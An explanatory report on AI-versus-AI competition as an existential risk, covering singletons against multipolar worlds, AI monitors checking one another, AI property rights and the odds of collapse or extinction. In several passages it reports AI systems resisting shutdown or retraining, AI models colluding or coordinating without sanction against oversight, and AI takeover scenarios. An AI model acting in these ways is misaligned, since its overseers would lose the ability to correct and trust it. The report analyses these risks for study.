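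Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences, at least while neither side has spent much on finding flaws in software. In a simple model, more searching by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender only later. Suppose the defender's software has ten flaws and each side independently has a probability f of finding any one of them. A flaw is usable only if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't, which has probability f(1 − f). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 61% when f is 10%, 94% when f is 50%, and about 9% when f is 99%.

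Even a flaw that the defender has found remains dangerous until users install the repair. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, was given a controlled test in which it used repairs that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

A leader that could win might still choose not to attack. If it values victory at 100, continued peace at 50 and a failed attack at 40, it gains by attacking whenever its chance of victory is above one in six. If rivals would punish a failed attack severely enough to reduce its value to 0, the leader would need a chance above one in two. Extra rivals also discourage attacks. A system with an 80% chance of beating any one rival has a 33% chance of beating all five, if there are five and the fights are independent. A system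 that isn't sure it is the leader also has more reason to work on defence.

In late 2026 the leading developers are close in capability. On Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October, and Google was closer to the front than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record. The best downloadable models were further behind, with cybersecurity scores matching those of the leading models from six or seven months earlier.

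Such small gaps make it less likely that one company will pull away through ordinary progress. They are less reassuring in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, where a six-month lead is long if an attack takes two months, and a one-month lead is long if an attack takes two weeks. Test scores also cannot reveal a model that a company keeps to itself. A government might find it easier than a company to win. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so the American government could gain an enormous lead by taking over the data centres on its territory.

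### Power that nobody can check

A single winner would end the rivalry, but people would then depend entirely on its behaviour. Bostrom compares this to putting all the eggs in one basket. When one country among many adopts a ruinous policy, it falls behind, its citizens can leave, and reformers can point to places that do better. None of this can happen if one authority rules everywhere. Bostrom adds that surveillance and other security technology might make such an authority permanent.

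This problem remains if the winner is a human government with obedient AI systems. *Law-Following AI* warns that a government's AI agents may be much more willing than people to follow unlawful orders unless their developers design them to obey the law. A government that replaced its officials and soldiers with such agents would remove some of its internal restraints just as its foreign rivals disappeared.

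Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a world with several powerful systems, but they accept that a singleton might be safer if conflict between those systems never ended. A singleton carries one large risk, while competition carries a smaller risk that recurs. Suppose a winner has an even chance of governing well for ever, and competition has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe in each decade. The cumulative risk from competition would pass 50% after about 135 years. Competition would be the better choice if people could use those years to make it safer, but the worse one if the risk stayed at 5% per decade.

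### Rivals that check one another

The main argument for letting many AI systems share power starts from doubt about whether any one of them will be good. In a thought experiment by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one system takes control, there is a 10% chance that it shares those values. If a hundred systems share power, about ten will share them, and those ten could form alliances with other systems, as small states do.

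Wu reaches the same conclusion by comparing scenarios. If most systems are hostile and one tries to exterminate people, rivals that would lose if it succeeded may oppose it. If most are friendly, they can enforce rules against one another's mistakes. For example, a system asked to make people happy might decide to drug everyone. Nothing would stop it if it had no equal, but other systems of similar power could.

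The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people could get reliable work from untrustworthy AI systems by having different ones propose and criticise plans, since it would be hard for systems with different training and information to conspire. The science-fiction writer David Brin has a related proposal, in which AI systems would expose one another's misconduct for a reward, much as opposing lawyers do in court.

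All of this depends on whether protection is easier than destruction. Among ten systems that each have a 10% chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is 65%, but the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. Ten systems are therefore much safer than one if a single friendly system can protect people from the rest, but much more dangerous if a single hostile system can kill everyone.

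A large number of AI systems can make a disaster likely even if each one is well behaved. If 100 systems operate independently and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Suppose five other AI systems check every action, and each catches half of the attempts that would end in disaster. If the checkers are independent, the chance that all five miss an attempt is 1/32, or about 3%. If they are identical, they all miss the same attempts, so half still get through.

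| Arrangement | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| One system, no checkers | 1% |
| 100 systems, no checkers | 63% |
| 100 systems, five identical checkers | 39% |
| 100 systems, five independent checkers | 3% |

Even with five independent checkers, the 100 systems are three times as dangerous as a single unchecked system. Seven checkers would reduce the risk to 0.8%. Mutual checking can therefore work very well, but only if the number of checkers grows faster than their failures become correlated and the checkers can act on what they find.

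Independent monitoring is also hard to achieve. Anderson recommends that monitors come from a different model family than the systems they watch, and notes that this is currently unusual. Even systems from different developers may cooperate. The Hyperdimensional commentary *on the loose* raises the possibility of large mixed groups of DeepSeek and Claude models working together across many cloud providers, which would make the groups very hard to dismantle.

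### Whom the checks protect

A balance of power protects those who are part of it, but not necessarily anyone else. If one of three equally strong AI systems seized a region of farmland that belonged to people, the other two would probably intervene to avoid having a stronger neighbour. If each took a third, the balance between them would stay the same and none would have a reason to object. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, but they did something similar in the late eighteenth century when they divided Poland among themselves.

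Wu quotes a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and a fisherman catches both. People might similarly recover some power while AI systems were busy competing with one another. But the fisherman is stronger than either animal and does not need the beach where they fight, whereas people would need the same electricity, land and water as the AI systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AI systems.

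The friendly systems in the thought experiment would object to any such division. Whether they could prevent it depends on how much power they had. Ten friendly systems out of a hundred might control 10% of the world's computing power, or much less if caring for people slowed their growth. They could do the most to prevent it if the other ninety needed their cooperation, for instance because the friendly systems ran the power stations. It is therefore important to know which systems control essential supplies, as well as how many are friendly.

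### Hobbes and the fishing boats

Checks work better when somebody has the authority to enforce them. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that leave harbour and hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back and earn nothing, while ten carry on and return with a full catch, so fewer captains may turn back next time. Bariach and Law expect AI agents to face similar choices without the fines and reputations that restrain people. They therefore want to invest as much in the conditions under which agents interact as in aligning each family of models.

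They compare this situation to the state of nature in *Leviathan* (1651), by the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes wrote that people live in constant strife without a common power to keep them in awe, because having good intentions does not protect them from others who may not. His solution was for everyone to give up some freedom to a sovereign, rather than to rely on making individuals better.

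The comparison with Hobbes's state of nature explains why a population of mostly decent agents could still behave badly, but it has limits. Most AI agents today have owners who can be sued or imprisoned, so the state of nature exists mainly where the law can't be enforced, such as between hostile states or among agents whose owners nobody can trace. Hobbes also thought people were equal enough that even the weakest could kill the strongest, which gave everyone a reason to submit to a sovereign. An AI system that was far stronger than its rivals would have much less reason to submit. If AI systems did create a sovereign, it might protect only them.

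In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), Andrea Baronchelli doubts that a single sovereign is likely or desirable. Baronchelli thinks it more likely that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them, but would prefer several institutions with different powers, as financial markets have. The experiment by Hyland-Wood and colleagues gives some support to this preference, since cheating stopped when three organisations had to approve each action. Baronchelli would judge any arrangement by whether a person harmed by the combined behaviour of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

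### Cheaper bargaining and inspection

AI could make agreements easier to reach as well as more necessary. Obadia (2026), in a plan for a programme at the British research agency ARIA, describes a future in which AI agents cheaply find partners and negotiate and verify deals for people. Many useful deals do not happen today because these steps cost too much.

Suppose smoke from a factory does $100 of harm to each of 1,000 households, or $100,000 in total, and a filter would cost $50,000. The households would gain by paying for the filter. But if negotiating takes each household $80 worth of time, the total cost rises to $130,000 and they won't make the deal. If an AI agent can negotiate for $1 per household, the total cost is $51,000. Some households might still refuse to pay and enjoy the clean air anyway, so a government may have to require everyone to contribute.

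Inspection that uses few resources could also make peace worthwhile for hostile systems. In the earlier bargaining example, A and B preferred war to a peace in which each had to spend 12 on defences. If reliable inspection let each spend only 4, both would prefer any split that gave A between 54 and 66 out of 100 to war. Each side's inspectors would need access to the other's software and data centres, but the other side may refuse if the inspectors could also find weaknesses there.

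AI could ease destructive competition as well as worsen it. AI Impacts gives the example of shopping tools. Shoppers currently pay little attention to small price differences, which leaves companies room to treat their workers well. AI tools that always find the lowest price could remove that room, but the same tools could help if shoppers told them to avoid companies that treat workers badly. AI agents that respond to attacks could likewise make nuclear deterrence either more or less stable.

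Better information about a race could also reduce or increase the danger. A developer that knows it has no chance may give up, but in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes greater risks if it knows the runner-up is close. When the leading developers are as close as they were in late 2026, openness about capabilities may therefore make them less careful unless they can also inspect one another's precautions.

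AI-assisted bargaining may also favour whoever has the better AI. Baronchelli reports on a market that Anthropic ran for a week in December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. In two simulated runs, a broken folding bike sold for $38 when a weaker model represented the seller and $65 when a stronger one did. People with the weaker model generally got worse deals but rated them almost equally fair. If a poor country bargained with a rich one in this way, it might accept terms that made it slowly lose control of its resources and not notice until it was too late to renegotiate.

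### Property and contracts for AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes protecting people by giving AI systems of roughly human ability the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The proposal doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. Companies already have these rights, although they are not human and often have aims that the public doesn't share.

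Under current law, AI systems are property. Salib and Goldstein argue that a company will want to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and that a capable system will therefore resist. Each side then has a reason to strike first. Threatening the system with punishment won't help, because it already expects to be switched off. A legal right not to be switched off won't help much either, because the system can't be sure that people will keep honouring it.

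Trade could change the incentives. In the table for the two firms, mutual care was worth 3 to each, recklessness against a careful rival was worth 4, and mutual recklessness was worth 1. The same payoffs can describe two sides choosing between peace and attack. If trade adds 2 to each side's payoff when both are peaceful, mutual peace is worth 5, more than the 4 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side does better by staying peaceful if it believes the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If trade adds 10, more than 10% is enough. Salib and Goldstein hope that many small contracts would build this trust.

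This works only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be profitable to hire someone who is worse than you at everything. Suppose an AI system can earn $1,000 with an hour of computing time, and would need that hour to repair a server. A person needs ten hours for the same repair. The system gains by hiring the person for anything less than $100 an hour.

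The argument requires computing time to be scarce. If the system can rent another hour of it for $2, as in the example based on Hanson's model, it will pay the person at most 20 cents an hour. Salib and Goldstein also accept that trade would stop protecting people if AI systems ran short of something people need to live, such as energy. Comparative advantage is therefore a good reason to expect trade for a time, but it does little to guarantee that people could live on what they earned.

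Property would also let AI systems buy weapons, influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. For example, the law could forbid AI systems to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. Systems that broke these rules could lose money or the right to trade. No AI system would have a right to privacy or to copy itself. Salib and Goldstein think rights would reduce the danger overall, because they expect dangerous systems without rights to attack soon. This argument is much less convincing for systems that would have accepted correction anyway, since rights would give them resources without preventing a war.

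The proposal to let AI systems sue and own property addresses their conflict with people, but it might also reduce rivalry among the systems. A system that could sue for sabotage would have less reason to retaliate, and one that owned property could lose it in a conflict. But AI systems might gain more from trading with one another than with people. Their cooperation can also turn against people, as shown by the unsanctioned coordination that companies and testers disclosed in 2026.

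Courts would find such rights and duties hard to enforce. Adrian McCullagh argues in an abstract (*McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026) that AI systems currently have no legal personality, so they can't hold property or bear responsibility themselves. Even if legislators gave them legal personality, *How to Count AIs* points out that AI systems can copy, split and merge, so a court might not be able to tell which one did the damage. A system that expected a fine could move its money to a copy, leaving the original with nothing.

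The law professor Eric Alston proposes automatic penalties for AI agents, backed by bonds posted in advance, so that the money can be collected without finding the culprit after the damage. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026), some harm will come from many agents that are each harmless alone, and some from agents whose owners no court can reach. If every agent had to deposit $10,000 before it could trade, a thousand agents that crashed a market together would forfeit $10 million, whoever owned them.

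The deposit, or bond, has to exceed what an agent could gain by breaking the rules, after allowing for the chance of escape. If the penalty system catches half of all violators and the rest keep their gains, a $10,000 bond deters any violation worth less than $10,000. Deterring a violation worth $1 million would require a bond of at least $1 million, which would exclude most small businesses from the market. No bond would be large enough to deter a system that expected to gain control of a country. Salib and Goldstein likewise accept that a court couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue.

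## From serious damage to extinction or lasting regression

AI Impacts doubts the third premise because competition has never wiped out humanity or set it back permanently. The Second World War, probably the deadliest contest between states, killed about 3% of the world's people, but world population was larger in 1950 than before the war. No known collapse has killed more than a fifth of humanity.

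History is a biased sample for judging the risk of extinction, because however common extinction is among intelligent species, those still able to study history will find none in their past. The bias is much smaller for disasters that kill half of humanity, since the survivors could record them, and history contains none of those either. Their absence is a fair reason to think that competition between people rarely does so much damage. It is a weaker reason to think the same of competition between AI systems, because they don't need food, water or air.

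Sienicki and Sienicki ask for a separate argument for each permanent outcome. They add that a society's failure to recover by a certain date, however late, doesn't prove that it never will. Evidence of permanence has to come from whatever is preventing the recovery.

### What extinction would require

In 2025 a team of three at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to work out how AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tested this hypothesis against nuclear war, disease and climate change.

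Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that even a nuclear war using every existing warhead would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction through disease or through a deliberate and extreme change to the climate, but either would be immensely hard to bring about because it would have to kill even the last fraction of one per cent of people. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the world.

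According to Vermeer, an AI system would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to get help from people and hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed

He says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. This is a problem for the argument that competition could lead to extinction, because that argument doesn't require any system to aim at extinction. If two AI systems fought a war that killed billions of people as a side effect, neither would have a reason to hunt down the survivors in the remaining villages.

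But the team studied particular threats, which did not include the slow displacement in Critch's production web. In that scenario, industry keeps taking land and water after most people are dead, because it no longer depends on people. Extinction without intent would require a harmful process that reaches every habitable place, continues after society collapses, and doesn't weaken as the population shrinks. Wars and financial crises usually don't meet these conditions because they run out of fighters, weapons or things to trade. Industrial expansion could meet them if machines did all the work.

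The chance of extinction also depends on whether the survivors' fates are linked. Suppose 100 isolated communities remain, and each has a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that nobody survives is about 1 in 38,000. If they all depend on the same process, such as the loss of breathable air, that chance could be as high as 90%.

A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI system in permanent control would be in no hurry, since it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. This is a good point about a single winner, but competing systems can't count on so much time, because a rival may defeat them. A long contest would also be dangerous for survivors. If a community has a 0.1% chance each year of losing its land to one of the systems, it has only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

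### AI systems that still need people

Today's AI systems would not outlast humanity by much. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and the chips come from a supply chain that runs through many countries. If 10% of the machines failed each year and nobody replaced them, only 12% would still work after 20 years, and about 1% after 44. The electricity would probably fail much sooner, because most power stations need regular repairs or deliveries of fuel.

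The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the RAND team considered AI unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at the time. AI systems have become much more capable since then, but their need for maintenance has changed less, because maintenance requires mines, factories and robots as well as intelligence.

A single system that understood it depended on people to maintain it would protect them, but several competing systems might not. Suppose protecting a town of engineers who keep a chip factory running takes 10 units of resources, and the factory is worth 4 units to each of five systems. Together the systems would gain a net 10 units by protecting the town, but a system that did so alone would lose 6. This is the same problem as the overfished lake, and the systems could solve it in the same way, with an agreement they could enforce.

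AI systems' dependence on people also offers only narrow protection. The systems might need a few million technicians but not the other eight billion people. Keeping the technicians alive would prevent extinction, but they might have no say in how the world was run.

The risk of extinction would therefore rise sharply once AI systems could run the whole supply chain, from ore to finished chips, without human workers. No such supply chain exists in late 2026. Governments could watch for one more easily than they could measure an AI system's aims, because mines and chip factories are large and hard to hide.

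### Garrett's explanation for a silent galaxy

If competition between AI systems usually destroyed both the systems and their makers, it might explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that AI is a "great filter", a barrier that almost no civilisation gets past, because it destroys civilisations before they can settle a second planet. In one version, rival groups use AI in their weapons, the systems escalate a conflict faster than anyone intended, and a nuclear war ends both the biological and the artificial civilisation.

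Garrett's estimate uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which civilisations appear by how long they last. He takes a value of 0.1 a year for the astronomical terms, which cover the formation of stars and suitable planets. He then assumes, optimistically, that one in ten suitable planets produces a technical civilisation. The number of civilisations sending out radio signals at any one time is therefore

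N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01L

where L is how long they go on transmitting, in years. If L is between 100 and 200 years, N is only 1 or 2, so the silence is unsurprising.

The silence is just as unsurprising if life or intelligence is rare. Garrett notes that biologists suggest probabilities many orders of magnitude below one in ten. If only one suitable planet in a million produces a technical civilisation, N is about 0.1 even when civilisations last a million years, and no later filter is needed to explain the silence.

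To be a filter, AI conflict would also have to stop nearly every civilisation, not just put them in serious danger. If one civilisation in 100 escaped and lasted a million years, the average lifetime would be about 10,000 years and N would be about 100.

The argument also requires the AI systems to perish. Garrett points out that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to spreading through space, so if AI systems usually killed their makers and then prospered, the galaxy might be full of them. The lack of detected signals is some evidence against that outcome, but it fits equally well with mutual destruction and with a galaxy where almost no civilisations ever developed radio. It therefore gives very little support to the idea that AI conflict usually destroys both the AI systems and their makers.

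### Recovery after a collapse

Researchers who have studied recovery mostly expect survivors to rebuild. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that they would have advantages over the first farmers, including domesticated crops and animals, and ruins full of metal that is easier to reforge than ore is to smelt. Civilisations have also arisen independently several times. Luisa Rodriguez thought a collapse was fairly unlikely to lead directly to extinction, even if 99.99% of people died. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, but does not rule out either.

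The historical evidence on recovery is encouraging but limited. Europe's population recovered from the Black Death in about two centuries, and Hiroshima's returned to its earlier level within about a decade of the atomic bomb. The city of Rome, however, took about 1,400 years to regain its peak population. Hiroshima also had help from the rest of Japan, and after a worldwide collapse no intact region would be left to send food or engineers.

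*How long until recovery after collapse* divides the rise of civilisation into three stages: from foraging to early farming, from early farming to a pre-industrial society, and from there to industry. Recovery time depends on how far back the survivors fall and on what counts as recovery. As a rough guide to the timescale, the table shows how long the population would take to return to eight billion at two constant growth rates.

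| Survivors | Growth of 1% a year | Growth of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million (99% die) | 460 years | 4,600 years |
| 800,000 (99.99% die) | 930 years | 9,200 years |
| 5,000 | 1,400 years | 14,300 years |

The lower rate is closer to what pre-industrial societies managed. Survivors could restart industry with far fewer than eight billion people, since the world had only about one billion in 1800. Recovery could be slower because earlier generations have burned much of the coal near the surface. Even so, the longest time in the table is short for a species that might last a million years, so a collapse becomes permanent only if something keeps preventing recovery.

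AI systems could prevent recovery or speed it up. If they all stopped when the electricity failed, the competition would end and people could rebuild much as Ord describes, though without any knowledge that existed only on computers, and perhaps without skills that nobody had practised since machines took over the work. If one helpful system survived with its own power supply, it could teach medicine and metalworking to people with no other teacher.

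The worst case for survivors is that rival AI systems keep fighting after a collapse. Suppose a town repairs a power station. System A could use the electricity, so system B has a reason to destroy the station, even if harming the town is not one of B's goals. The same would be true of every mine, port and factory that people restored. A and B would both do better if they agreed to leave such places alone, but there might be nobody to enforce the agreement.

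### What could keep society down for centuries

Competition tends to end stagnation, because whoever escapes first gains an advantage. Suppose the world consists of 200 regions, all stuck at a low level of technology, and each has a 1% chance of escaping per century. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one region escapes within a century is 87%. Its neighbours can then copy it, or it can conquer them. Lasting stagnation therefore requires a cause that acts on every region at once.

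One such cause would be a world authority that forbids development. That would be a singleton, so the competition would already have ended.

A more relevant cause is mutual suppression, in which several AI-backed powers attack any power that begins to pull ahead. Suppose a power gains 10 from a secret breakthrough but loses 30 if its rivals discover the work and destroy it. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. With good enough surveillance, nobody tries, and development stops although every power would like to go further. This could last for a long time, but it would have to survive every alliance, technical surprise and change of leadership, and a single successful breakthrough could end it.

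Society could also collapse repeatedly if each new civilisation built competing AI systems. Suppose that each time, it has a 20% chance of getting through safely, a 5% chance of extinction and a 75% chance of another collapse followed by recovery. The cycle eventually ends, with an 80% chance of getting through and a 20% chance of extinction. Repeated collapse therefore mostly delays the final outcome, but in this example it also makes extinction four times as likely as in a single attempt.

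The escape argument is much weaker for self-government. A region that rediscovers the steam engine becomes richer and stronger than its neighbours, but one that takes decisions back from its AI systems may become slower and poorer, and so might lose out to them. If AI-run economies and armies outperform those that people control, the loss of human control could last even while technology improves. This concern fits Belfield's view that the more important question about recovery is which ethical and political systems would dominate the rebuilt world.

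### Small disruptions that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The "decisive" hypothesis concerns an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

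Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens closely, and nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared. Any one of these problems might be manageable, but together they use up the trust, money and spare capacity that a society needs in an emergency.

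A simple model shows when small disruptions add up. Suppose a society has a reserve of 100, which stands for its ability to absorb damage. Each disruption removes 10, and the society repairs 8 before the next one. The reserve therefore falls by 2 each time, and after 31 disruptions and repairs it is down to 38. The society could have survived a shock of 40 at the start, but now the same shock would cause a collapse. If it could repair 10 or more between disruptions, the damage would never accumulate.

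Competition could cause more disruptions, and it could slow repairs if companies cut their reserves and emergency staff to save money. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how damage can also delay its own repair. For example, when communications fail, engineers can't coordinate the work to restore them.

Jedlička objects that in Kasirzadeh's scenario, as in the one by Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only ever makes matters worse. Real societies often try harder after things go wrong. If repairs in the model rise by one tenth of whatever is missing from the reserve, then when 20 is missing, the society repairs 8 + 2 = 10 after each disruption. That is enough to stop the decline, so the reserve never falls below 80 and the shock of 40 does not destroy the society. The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends on whether people notice the decline and can still respond to it.

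Even if the hypothesis is right about how a collapse starts, the collapse need not be permanent. A society that has lost its reserves will collapse more easily, but its survivors would still have land, tools and time. Kasirzadeh's definition includes a failure to recover, but the gradual loss of resilience does not by itself explain that failure.

### Putting a probability on the argument

Splitting the third premise into a global collapse and a failure to recover makes all three easier to estimate. All the numbers in this table are invented.

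| Step, given that the earlier steps have happened | First estimate | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between AI systems does serious harm | 0.5 | 1 |
| Nothing stops it in time | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The damage becomes a global collapse | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Humanity never recovers | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **All four** | **0.3%** | **4.8%** |

Doubling every estimate makes the result 16 times as high. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of two at each step, which is not much on questions like these, could therefore disagree about whether the danger is remote or urgent.

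A common mistake is to estimate each step separately, as if the steps were independent. They share causes. AI systems that are powerful enough to defeat every safeguard are also more likely to cause a global collapse and to obstruct recovery. Suppose there is an even chance that future AI systems will be weak or strong:

| Step | Weak systems | Strong systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
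| Nothing stops it | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Global collapse | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| No recovery | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| **All four** | **0.002%** | **2.5%** | **1.3%** |

The averages for the four steps are the same as in the first estimate, but the chance of the whole sequence is about 1.3%, or four times as high. Nearly all of that chance comes from the world with strong systems. Multiplying the estimates for the four steps gives the right answer only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, because those steps would be evidence that the systems are strong.

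Some kinds of serious harm could also reduce the risk of extinction or lasting regression. An early disaster that killed thousands of people might persuade governments to act, which would make it more likely that the competition stopped before a larger disaster.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a calculation of this kind covers only outcomes that involve a catastrophe. People could also lose control of society gradually and permanently without one, so the probability of that has to be added. If it were 2%, the total in the first estimate would rise from 0.3% to 2.3%, and most of the risk would come from gradual loss of control.

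They also warn against judging a safeguard by its effect on a single step. Suppose the chance of a global collapse is 3%, and one collapse in ten is permanent. A better power grid prevents most of the milder collapses. The chance of collapse falls to 1%, but one in five of the remaining collapses is permanent. The last step, from collapse to permanent collapse, has become twice as likely, but the overall chance of a permanent collapse has fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%.

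Calculations of this type give unstable results. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) assigns rough probabilities to six premises about AI systems that seek power and escape human control. Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 through this route at about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% by May 2022.

### What experts have estimated

Surveys of experts rarely separate competition between AI systems from other dangers. In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it. Of these, 75 replied. Two scenarios resembled parts of the argument about competition. In one, several AI systems that had accidentally learned to seek influence failed catastrophically.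 In the other, developments in AI worsened a war between people.

The respondents' median estimate of each scenario's share of the total risk was between 10% and 12.5% for the five named scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". If AI had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a scenario with a 12.5% share would have a 1.25% chance of happening. The respondents disagreed a great deal, and at least one gave 70% or more to each scenario. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

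In a much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can change their answers. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from "competitive dynamics" by late 2030 at 16.6% if organisations and governments added no new safeguards, and at 7% if they added practical and cost-effective ones. This was one of the largest reductions among the 24 risks, so the experts seem to think that people could do a lot to contain this risk.

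These percentages give much less reason for alarm about extinction or lasting collapse, because the study set a far lower threshold for catastrophe. It counted harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of what the world produces in a year. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The study also defined competitive dynamics as a race between developers or states, so the 16.6% doesn't measure the danger from AI systems that compete with each other.

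The probabilities of the 24 risks also cannot be added up. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. If the risks overlapped completely, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a combined probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

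*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same kind of question to AI models, using the wording of a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The models' answers are poor evidence about the real risk because their training texts included people's published estimates.
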